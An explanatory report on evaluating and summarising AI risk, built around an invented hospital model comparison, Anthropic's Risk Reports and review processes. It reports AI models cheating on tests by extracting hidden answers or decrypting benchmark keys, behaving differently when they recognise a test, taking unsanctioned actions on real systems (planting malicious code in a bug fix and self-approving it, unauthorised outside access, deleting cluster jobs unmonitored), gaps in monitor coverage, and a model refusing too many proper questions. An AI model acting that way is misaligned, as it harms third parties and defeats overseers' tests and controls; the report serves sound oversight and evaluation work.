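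| Proper questions without an immediate answer, with filter | 10% | 8.4%: pass | 8.2%: pass | 16.3%: fail |

The figures in the last row are higher than the models' own refusal rates because a patient also has to wait whenever the filter blocks an answer. Model A refused 15 of the 500 questions, and the filter blocked 8 of its dangerous answers and 19 of its safe ones. That left 42 questions without an immediate answer, nearly three times as many as the refusals alone.

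Refusals alone do not explain Model C's low error rate. When refused questions are excluded, 5 of its 440 answers were dangerous (1.1%), compared with 2.1% for Model A and 3.1% for Model B. Model C may still have refused the hardest questions, which the pharmacists could check by reading the ones it refused.

No model passes both limits, so the committee should not approve any of them yet. The matrix shows that Models A and B need a better filter, which the pharmacy can work on, and that Model C needs to refuse less often. Model C's refusals depend mainly on its developer, although different instructions might help.

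With the improved filter, which catches 90% of dangerous answers, the yearly figures fall to 200 for Model A, 300 for Model B and 100 for Model C. Model B now exactly meets the limit, and Model C still leaves too many patients without an answer. Only Model A meets both limits with some margin, which is a good reason for the group to choose it.

The figures for Models B and C are less certain than they look, because the filter's test set included real mistakes only from Model A. The group assumed that the filter catches the same share of every model's mistakes, so it should label those results as estimates, as CAISI did for DeepSeek. A quick first check would be to run the 15 dangerous answers from Model B and the five from Model C through the filter.

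## When does a comparison matrix mislead?

A comparison matrix can mislead even if every figure in it is correct. In the invented hospital group's matrix from October 2026, Model C passes on dangerous answers. The group tolerates 300 dangerous answers a year reaching patients, and at the model's measured rate of 1%, the first version of the reply filter would let through 200. But that rate is based on only five dangerous answers out of 500.

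### Differences that chance could produce

With a different set of 500 questions, Model C might have given three dangerous answers, or nine. Testers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for small tests with pass-or-fail results. If p is the measured rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

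(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval gives 0.4% to 2.3% for Model C and 1.1% to 3.6% for Model A. The ranges in the hospital's matrix start slightly lower because the group used a more cautious formula. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), puts Model C's upper limit at 1.9%. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) notes that the Wilson interval works better for rates close to 0 or 1.

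The difference matters most when a test finds no failures, because the textbook formula then gives a range of 0% to 0%. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice from language models, a result of no failures in 65 responses has a Wilson upper limit of 5.6%. If 65 of the hospital's questions were about blood thinners and Model A answered all of them safely, a cell that read only "0%" would leave out the same 5.6% upper limit.

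Model A gave ten dangerous answers and Model C gave five. If the two models were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 30% of the time, as it would with 15 coin tosses. Both models answered the same questions, so the testers can also count only the questions where one model gave a dangerous answer and the other didn't. Even if Model A gave dangerous answers to all five of the questions where Model C did, the remaining split would be 5–0, which would happen by chance 1 time in 16 in one direction or the other. The usual standard is 1 in 20, so the test doesn't show that either model is safer.

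Two models' intervals can overlap even when chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between them. Model B's interval, 1.8% to 4.9%, overlaps with Model C's, but chance would produce a split as uneven as their 15–5 only about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that Model C is safer than Model B, and the group could only learn this by testing the difference directly.

The uncertainty also makes it unclear whether Model C passes. If its true rate were at the upper limit, 2.32%, the first filter would let 464 dangerous answers a year reach patients, which is above the tolerance. A test of 2,500 questions with 25 dangerous answers would give the same 1% rate but an upper limit of about 1.5%. At that limit, about 294 dangerous answers a year would reach patients, just inside the tolerance.

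This calculation treats the filter's 80% catch rate as exact. The filter caught 160 of 200 dangerous answers, so its true catch rate could be as low as 74%, in which case about 380 dangerous answers would get through. The group would need to test the filter on more answers and ask the model more questions.

### How weights and rescaling change the winner

Some committees want one overall score for each model. A common method is to rescale each measure so that the worst model in the table gets 0 and the best gets 100, then take a weighted average. Model A's 2% rate of dangerous answers is halfway between B's 3% and C's 1%, so it gets 50 for safety. It refused 3% of proper questions, close to B's 2% and far from C's 12%, so it gets 90 for helpfulness.

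| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Helpfulness | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Score with equal weights | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Score with 80% of the weight on safety | 58 | 20 | 80 |

Model A ranks first when all criteria have equal weight, but Model C ranks first when safety has 80% of the weight. The lead changes at about 64%, and sensible committee members could choose a safety weight on either side of that.

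Suppose Model B's developer now withdraws it. Model A becomes the worst remaining model for safety and the best for helpfulness, so its safety score falls from 50 to 0 and its helpfulness score rises from 90 to 100. Model C's scores stay the same. With equal weights, A and C now tie at 50. With 55% of the weight on safety, A beats C by 68 to 55 when B is in the table but loses by 45 to 55 without it.

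This happens because rescaling determines how many refusals count as much as one dangerous answer, a ratio nobody on the committee chose. With Model B in the table, rates of dangerous answers span two percentage points and refusal rates span ten, so with equal weights one dangerous answer counts as much as five refusals. Without Model B, the spans are one point and nine, so one dangerous answer counts as much as nine refusals.

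A supplier could exploit this by getting the group to add a fourth model with no chance of winning. If that model gave dangerous answers to 11% of questions, Models A and C would look almost equally safe, with safety scores of 90 and 100. As long as the fourth model's refusal rate was between 2% and 12%, Model A would beat Model C overall by 90 to 80, even with 80% of the weight on safety.

The group can avoid the problem by fixing both ends of each scale before the tests. Better still, it could decide how many refusals it would accept to prevent one dangerous answer. Model A is preferable if that number is below nine, and Model C if it is above nine. Choosing the number is hard, but a committee that picks "equal weights" also chooses one, without realizing it.

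If each measure has its own pass mark, the group doesn't have to decide how to weigh refusals against dangerous answers. It compares each model with a fixed limit, so withdrawing Model B doesn't affect the others, and a model can't make up for dangerous answers by refusing less often. In October, Model A's score of 70 would have put it first even though 400 of its dangerous answers would have reached patients each year, 100 more than the group tolerates.

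Pass marks can separate models that barely differ, passing one that lets 299 dangerous answers through and failing one that lets 301 through. They also can't rank two models that both pass. It therefore makes sense to rule models out with pass marks first, then use a stated trade-off to choose among the rest.

After a pilot evaluation, NIST planned to explore weights for the measures in CoRIx, its trial index for AI systems. It was also still developing ways to carry the uncertainty in each measurement through the calculation.

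### Whether a test matches its label

The hospital's testers measured answers to questions about adult doses. If they labelled that row "medication safety", a reader might assume it covered dangerous combinations of drugs. A confidence interval doesn't account for this gap, because it shows only how much the score might vary if the testers had picked different questions about adult doses.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues warn in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that some ways of calculating benchmark results rest on unrecognised assumptions about the test. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, adds that common approaches can confuse different notions of performance. For example, a 2% failure rate on 500 questions written by pharmacists may differ from the rate on questions typed by worried patients at night.

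The result in a row can also depend on the scoring rules. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of software task it can handle, measured by how long a person would need. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate was 11 hours or 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating, so a cell containing either number alone would be badly misleading. CAISI advises evaluators to check that tasks and scoring measure what they intend and that models can't game them.

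A valid average score can still be irrelevant to some buyers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions designed to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The hospital's assistant handles only text, so the overall scores would understate how reliable a model might be there. If patients could send photographs of pill packets, the results on images would matter much more than the average.

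### Tests that are too easy or already known

A test is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. The remaining differences are often too small to distinguish from chance, so the test's row in the matrix no longer helps a buyer choose. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests. A row of scores near 100% may therefore show only that the test is old, and it does not establish that the models can withstand a new attack.

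Contamination means that a model has had access to the answers, either in training or, if it can search the web, during the test itself. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes contamination during a test of how well models find obscure information online. Some of BrowseComp's answers have leaked into academic papers and blog posts, and in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted the answers. A high score obtained by decrypting answers shows ingenuity rather than the research skill named in the matrix row.

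The usual remedy is to keep questions private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. The hospital's questions are private too, but each developer receives them when the testers run its model. The group should therefore get each developer to promise in writing not to train on them, and write new questions for the next round.

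### One right answer or sixteen

*Humanity's First Exam* also shows how much a score depends on whether testers measure a model's best performance or its consistency. The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each model and used the results to estimate the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts at a family (four per question), and the chance of getting all 16 right.

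| Model | Right on a single attempt | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% ± 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% ± 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% ± 7.6 |

The four models are practically identical at their best. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt and 29.4 points behind on all 16 attempts. Much of the increase comes from the scoring, because one mistake fails the whole family. If a model's mistakes were independent, a 97.8% success rate on single attempts would give it only about a 70% chance of getting all 16 right. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that because it tends to fail the same few questions every time.

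Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so these results don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. The questions were also not trivial for people, who got about 91% of the original ones right.

The hospital asked each question only once. If Model A gives a dangerous answer to a certain question one time in six, the testers had a five-in-six chance of seeing a safe one. Repeating and rewording the questions would help reveal such cases and would show whether a mistake is consistent enough for the pharmacy to find and block.

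Five attempts at the same 500 questions provide more information about those questions but none about other questions patients might ask, so they are not equivalent to a test of 2,500 different questions. For the same reason, Kelly and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole families of questions instead of individual answers.

### Models that recognise or misread a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how often six models acted safely in tests and in similar situations in real use, for example when an agent came across a warning or a restriction partway through a long task. All six acted safely less often in the tests, which is the opposite of the obvious worry that models will behave better when tested.

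Hsu and Arnesen think the models' beliefs about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose in their reasoning. In an experiment, telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the right purpose raised the score substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered the score.

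*AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* (Brinsa, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.1 Sol. The model succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings, and 18% when told that the same test was about resisting prompt injection. This may be because a model on guard against planted instructions mistakes a genuine warning for one and ignores it. OpenAI researchers had already described models that correctly recognise a safety test but are wrong about which behaviour it rewards.

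A gap like this matters more in a comparison matrix if it affects some models more than others, and a small experiment suggests that it may. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, both with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
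|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line doubled the apparent gap between the models, from 23 points to 46. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result, because the line revealed what the test measured as well as that it was a test.

Buyers can't easily correct for these effects with published figures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high on test awareness in 43% of its automated safety audits, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A high score required the model's awareness to shape a substantive choice. But cheema says Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

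More realistic tests should reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes testing a new model on real conversations from a recent release, with identifying details removed. The hospital has no past conversations with an assistant, but it could use the questions patients ask its pharmacists every day. With names removed and spelling uncorrected, those questions would look much less like an exam than 500 tidy ones about doses. After launch, the group should compare the rate of dangerous answers in real use with that in the tests.

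### Is a flawed table better than none?

Defenders of comparison matrices can accept all these criticisms and reply that a committee without a matrix would rely on impressions, which are worse. A member who had seen one good demonstration of Model B might argue for it without knowing that it gave the most dangerous answers.

Research on exam marking gives this reply some support. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews a century of evidence that human judges are inconsistent. In studies from 1912 and 1913, teachers marking identical exams gave marks dozens of points apart. In the clinical exams for a British medical qualification, the examiner's strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

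This evidence is about marking students, so it applies only indirectly to choosing a model, but it also raises doubts about the matrix itself. In one of the studies, 28 graders of computing work almost never agreed, even though they used the same marking guide. The pharmacists who decide which answers are "dangerous" are graders too, so at least two of them should mark a sample independently, and the matrix should include how often they agreed.

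Defenders of the matrix are still right in most cases, because other people can check a table. A colleague who doubts Model C's pass can find the five dangerous answers, recalculate the interval and ask for more questions, which they couldn't do with an impression. The argument fails if the table contains only colours or total scores, because readers can't check those either and may trust the table more than they should.

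### Repairs that work

Intervals and raw counts take almost no effort to include, and the hospital's matrix already gives them for the models without a filter. A reader who prefers a different interval formula can apply it to the counts. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI's draft guidance on benchmark tests also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors.

A sensitivity check varies one assumption at a time to see whether the decision changes. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals and technical failures as wrong answers, then recalculated the scores counting them all as right. Only three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, so the ranking depends little on that choice.

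The ranking depends much more on effort settings. When the models had less time to reason, GPT-6.2 Astra fell at least 18 points, to about 74% or lower, on the measure that requires 16 right answers. Gemini 4 Neon, third at full effort with 85.8%, barely changed. A buyer who planned to use the lower setting to save money would therefore have reason to prefer Gemini 4 Neon.

The hospital group can do the same for its improved filter, which caught 180 of 200 dangerous answers. The table shows roughly how many dangerous answers would reach patients each year under different assumptions, compared with the limit of 300.

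| Assumption | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rates as measured | 200 | 300 | 100 |
| Each model's error rate at its upper limit | 360 | 490 | 230 |
| Filter catches only 85% | 300 | 450 | 150 |
| Both of these | 550 | 730 | 350 |

The last row is deliberately pessimistic, because both estimates are unlikely to be so far off in the same direction. Model C gives the fewest dangerous answers in every row but still refuses too many questions, so Model A remains the best choice of the three. However, Model A's pass is much less secure than it appears from the first row.

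The last repair is to write "not tested" instead of a score in any cell that has no result. Suppose the group adds a third measure, resistance to hidden instructions in pasted text, but runs out of time to test Model C. With three equal weights, Model C's overall score could be anywhere from 33 to 67, depending on the missing result. A spreadsheet will show 50 if it skips the missing result or 33 if it counts it as zero, and either number would look like a measured score.

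## What should the executive summary tell decision makers?

Some members of a release committee will read only the executive summary, so a warning that appears only in the comparison matrix or the risk register may never reach them. The summary should state:

- the decision the committee has to make, and what the auditor advises;
- the exact system and version, including its safeguards;
- the main residual risks, each beside the limit the organisation agreed in advance;
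- the conditions of release, such as a restriction to adult patients;
- what nobody tested;
- how confident the auditor is, and why;
- what would reverse the advice.

The decision comes first because it determines which facts matter. Without it, a committee can spend an hour discussing whether a model is good without settling whether to launch this version next month. The last item, what would change the advice, is easy to forget, and it was missing from all 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues read. A committee that has this information can order the missing test instead of arguing about the existing one.

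### Anthropic's summary table

A three-page table summarises Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which runs to more than 100 pages. Each of the table's four columns covers one catastrophic threat. The rows give a description of the threat, the models examined, their current use and capabilities, the mitigations, the outlook and an overall rating.

The layout makes the threats easy to compare. Novel chemical and biological weapons have the highest rating, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", but the only mitigation in that column is continued monitoring of what the models can do. The column for known weapons lists filters, rewards for finding weaknesses, user vetting and protection against theft. A board member could notice this difference within a minute and ask about it. Anthropic answers in the row on capabilities, where it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced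 groups make novel weapons. The board member would then know that the rating depends heavily on one judgement.

The table also gives only one rating per threat, without specifying which of two risks it describes. The body of the report considers both the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Anthropic's board would mainly need the first to judge the company's own conduct, while a government would also need the second.

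Some cells also give a single rating to things that a reader might want to judge separately. The rating for known weapons covers both Opus 4.6 and the less protected Sonnet 4. The rating for sabotage, in which a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions, covers eight pathways, from poisoning the training data of later models to manipulating decisions in major governments.

The entry "internal monitoring" does not show how much the monitors cover. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's second report, lists the sampling rates. One monitor checked all the extended reasoning from common agent software, while another sampled 0.2% of some internal traffic and 0.02% of the rest. In one incident, an agent outside this monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out only because the jobs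 were gone.

A summary should also list the serious risks it leaves out, since readers may otherwise assume that its columns cover all of them. Cyberattacks, for example, have no column or rating because they are not one of the four threats in Anthropic's policy, even though, according to the same commentary, they influenced the August report more than anything else.

Below February's table, Anthropic concludes that the risk from each threat is low and that its work to date passes a "societal cost-benefit test", because the company is in a position to do beneficial things. The evidence on benefits comes almost 80 pages later. The conclusion justifies past decisions, which suits a periodic report, but a release committee needs a recommendation about the next decision.

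### How the ratings changed by August

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later renamed misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research that upsets the balance of power or escapes human control | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

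All four threats now have the same basic rating, so that rating no longer helps a reader decide which threat needs attention first. Three of the ratings rose, for different reasons. The rating for known weapons changed after Anthropic discovered that its filters had not been running for contractors.

The misalignment risk rating rose mainly because Anthropic had become less certain. The August report supports its rating with eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to plan or act without overseers noticing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false, so it is an obvious candidate to include when the summary explains what would reverse the conclusion. Anthropic thought the claims supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low" as a precaution. Mowshowitz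 adds that the eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, so the overall rating could not have been "very low" anyway.

The uncertainty came mainly from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the new rating on 14 August.

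A rise like this reflects weaker evidence rather than a finding that the models have become more dangerous. The usual response to a dangerous test result is a stronger safeguard, but if nobody yet understands an incident, someone should investigate it first. A summary could make this clear in one sentence: "The argument supports very low, but the rating is low until staff have reviewed the AISI transcripts."

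A summary should also give the cut-off date for its evidence and any later event that affected the conclusion. For example, the August report covers events up to 15 July, but AISI ran its tests between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic (2025) did part of this in a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which focused largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025.

Even a correct cut-off date does not show how thoroughly anyone has searched the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Staff found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. They found the fourth in August, in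 transcripts that the first search had missed. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of February's report. Anthropic therefore published its February ratings without knowing about the incident. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

On automated research, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer capture increases in what its models can do. The outlook row of February's table contained an early warning that current methods were becoming saturated. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also concluded that the February report did not adequately support its rating.

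Without useful test scores, the rating depends more on staff judging how much AI speeds up their work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI research had become significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic's policy bases its danger threshold on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A board would learn more from "faster, but not yet doubled, in the judgement of staff" than from "low", because the longer wording includes both the threshold and the type of evidence.

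### Ratings that are hard to compare

The rating for novel weapons stayed the same even though Anthropic's findings about its models' capabilities changed. In February, Anthropic judged that its best model could not help well-resourced groups make such weapons. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it concluded that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. Anthropic still judged the model below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. Better safeguards could justify an unchanged rating, because the rating describes the risk that remains after safeguards. But someone who compared only the two ratings would probably miss the change in capabilities.

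The categories changed too. February's definition of sabotage included inadvertent harm by a model. According to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes honest mistakes, so the rating rose even though the category had narrowed. Anthropic (2026) also revised its threshold for novel weapons in May. A summary that compares ratings over time should flag such changes.

Some readers misunderstood the changes. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes automated research as still "low", but February's table rated it "Very low". The sentence below that table, which called all four risks low, may have caused the mistake.

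Press coverage made a more serious error, treating a potentially catastrophic threat as a smaller hazard. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) divided the August report into "Threat Model 1", for catastrophic harms, and "Threat Model 2", for smaller hazards. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) then reported that the risk from the smaller hazards had risen from very low to low. But the threat it described, models tampering with an organisation's systems, is the misalignment threat, which Anthropic numbers first among its autonomy threats and considers potentially catastrophic. Anthropic's numbering makes such errors likely because it starts again for weapons, so "threat model 2" in February's report could mean either automated research or novel weapons. A summary should give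 each risk a plain name and put the worst plausible outcome next to its rating.

### What people understand by "very low"

Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but February's table contains only verbal ratings. Research on such words suggests readers may not agree on what they mean.

In 1951, US intelligence analysts described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had agreed to the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the odds. When he asked them, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

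Patients have similar trouble with medicine leaflets. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients about the Side Effects of Medicines*, asked people taking cholesterol drugs how likely the drugs were to give them pancreatitis. Those who read that it was a "rare" side effect estimated 18% on average, while those who saw a number estimated about 2%. In European leaflets, "rare" means no more than 1 in 1,000, so both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw a number were much closer.

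Official scales also define the same term differently. "Very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10% in reports by the UN's climate panel, but 5% to 20% in the standard for US intelligence analysis. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in 24 countries tended to read the climate panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought their interpretations closer to the panel's.

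"Very low risk" is even more ambiguous than "very unlikely", because risk combines likelihood with severity. Anthropic focused on forms of sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If, to use invented numbers, such a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening within ten years, and there is a 1% chance of sabotage raising this to 3%, then on average sabotage adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Someone thinking about likelihood might call this very low. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone, the increase amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths, and someone thinking about those deaths probably wouldn't call the risk very low.

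The summary should give a range for the likelihood and describe the harm, as in "Very low: staff estimate a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year of an incident that kills at least 1,000 people." A developer might fairly object that it has too little data for a single figure, which would look more scientific than it is. A range covering a factor of 100 shows how uncertain the estimate is, which readers can't tell from "very low" alone. If staff can't agree on even a wide range, the summary should say so, because a committee would want to know that before relying on the label.

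### Counts and single grades

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises a government evaluator's account of the same events, which gives counts where Anthropic gave ratings. The evaluator, AISI, ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve the change.

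"Ten runs out of 122" is much harder to misread than "low", and the description of the worst case gives a sense of the severity. But the summary should also give the test conditions alongside the counts. Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43 come to 21%, but this is not an estimate of how often the public version would attack someone, because AISI tested the model on only one challenge and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. To make a decision, a committee also needs to know whether the safeguards would have stopped those actions and how much of this risk it had agreed to accept.

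CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models is also easy to understand, but it measures how the model compares with its competitors. A model that far behind could still be too dangerous for a particular product.

Executives often prefer one grade for the whole system, which takes seconds to read and can show whether a document needs urgent attention. But several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If four independent disasters each had a 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 7.8%, which an executive who read "low" four times would probably not expect.

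A grade based on an average can also hide a failure, as when Model C's few dangerous answers offset its many refusals. It is safer to cap the overall grade at the worst result on any measure with a pass mark. Kim and colleagues' scheme has a similar protection against inadequate access. The summary should name the result that determined the grade, so the committee knows what to fix.

### The hospital group's summary

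In October 2026, the invented hospital group had only the first version of its reply filter. Models A and B exceeded the limit on dangerous answers, which left Model C as the only candidate. This is the summary its audit team might have written:

> The committee must decide whether to launch the medicines assistant with Model C (October 2026 version) and version 1 of the reply filter. The audit team advises waiting. About 200 dangerous answers a year would reach patients, which is within the limit of 300, but there could plausibly be as many as 460. Confidence in this dosing estimate is low because it comes from five dangerous answers in 500. About 16% of proper questions would get no immediate answer, which exceeds the 10% limit. Nobody has tested children's doses or questions in Polish, so any launch must exclude both. The advice will change if a test of 2,500 new questions finds at most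 25 dangerous answers and the share of proper questions without an immediate answer falls to 10%.

The number 25 is the highest that keeps the upper estimate within the limit of 300 a year; with 26, it would be about 304. Fixing the number before the test prevents an argument afterwards over whether 28 is close enough.

The calculation also shows that the larger test may be a poor use of time. Even if Model C's true error rate is exactly 1%, it has only about a 55% chance of giving 25 or fewer dangerous answers. A better filter would help more. With the version the pharmacy tested in November, about 230 of Model C's dangerous answers would reach patients each year, even at the upper limit of its current error rate. Its refusals would still prevent a launch.

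The new filter also brings Model A within the limit, so the committee needs a new summary. About 200 of Model A's dangerous answers would reach patients each year, or 360 at the upper limit of its error rate, and about 9% of proper questions would get no immediate answer. The medical director accepted the risk based on the estimate of 200, but in October the audit team advised against Model C partly because of its upper limit. The new summary should either apply the same rule to Model A or explain why the committee should relax it. If a test of 2,500 questions again found an error rate of 2%, Model A would pass under either rule.

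## Who checks the documents, and do they change decisions?

Developers do most of the checking themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* looked at who ran 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68% of them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, company staff also decide whether the results are good enough.

### Sign-off at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, subject experts at the company assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They send their decision,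 the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

The board and the Trust therefore learn of most decisions after the chief executive has made them. Their approval is required only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers already create. This exception is sensible, because a company could use that argument to justify almost any release as long as a competitor was equally careless.

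Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report for every new model, so the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release particular models separately from the approval of Risk Reports.

An outside review is required only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare a report too heavily redacted, but Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, it did not request one for the August report.

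The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust. By then the chief executive has normally approved the report, so the review is more likely to influence the next decision than the current one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

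OpenAI's policy, as of November 2025, has better timing because internal reviewers receive its reports on capabilities and safeguards before each release. Its commitment to outside checks is looser, with a promise to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes these evaluators' work as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Neither of these OpenAI documents makes a release depend on an outsider's approval, and Anthropic's policy doesn't either.

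Illinois has gone further than either company. Its law SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its rules on safety frameworks.

### What internal auditors do

Colleagues who comment on a draft mainly test its argument. Internal auditors, who report to the board independently of management, check whether the organisation followed its own procedures and whether its controls work.

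In the invented hospital group, the head of pharmacy owns the risk of harmful doses and the medical director has accepted it. An internal auditor would check that the director signed before the launch and that the filter's 90% catch rate matches the raw test records. The auditor would also ask for proof that pharmacists read a sample of replies, as the guardrail framework requires. If the pharmacists had skipped this review for three weeks, the board should hear about it even if no patient had been harmed.

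Anthropic's policy includes some elements of internal audit. The company promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy and, about once a year, a third-party review of whether it followed the main procedures. The yearly review does not cover the quality of decisions, so a company could pass it by sending a badly reasoned report to all the right people. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. But the policy does not require internal reviewers to be independent of the managers they review, and this independence is the main feature of internal audit.

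Internal critics can still be frank. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* was published in 2025 with two separate reviews, one by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and one by METR. The report largely agrees with both reviews but does not endorse every concern, and it explains that Anthropic chose to publish before everyone had reached consensus. Readers could therefore see where Anthropic's own experts disagreed.

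### Four levels of assurance

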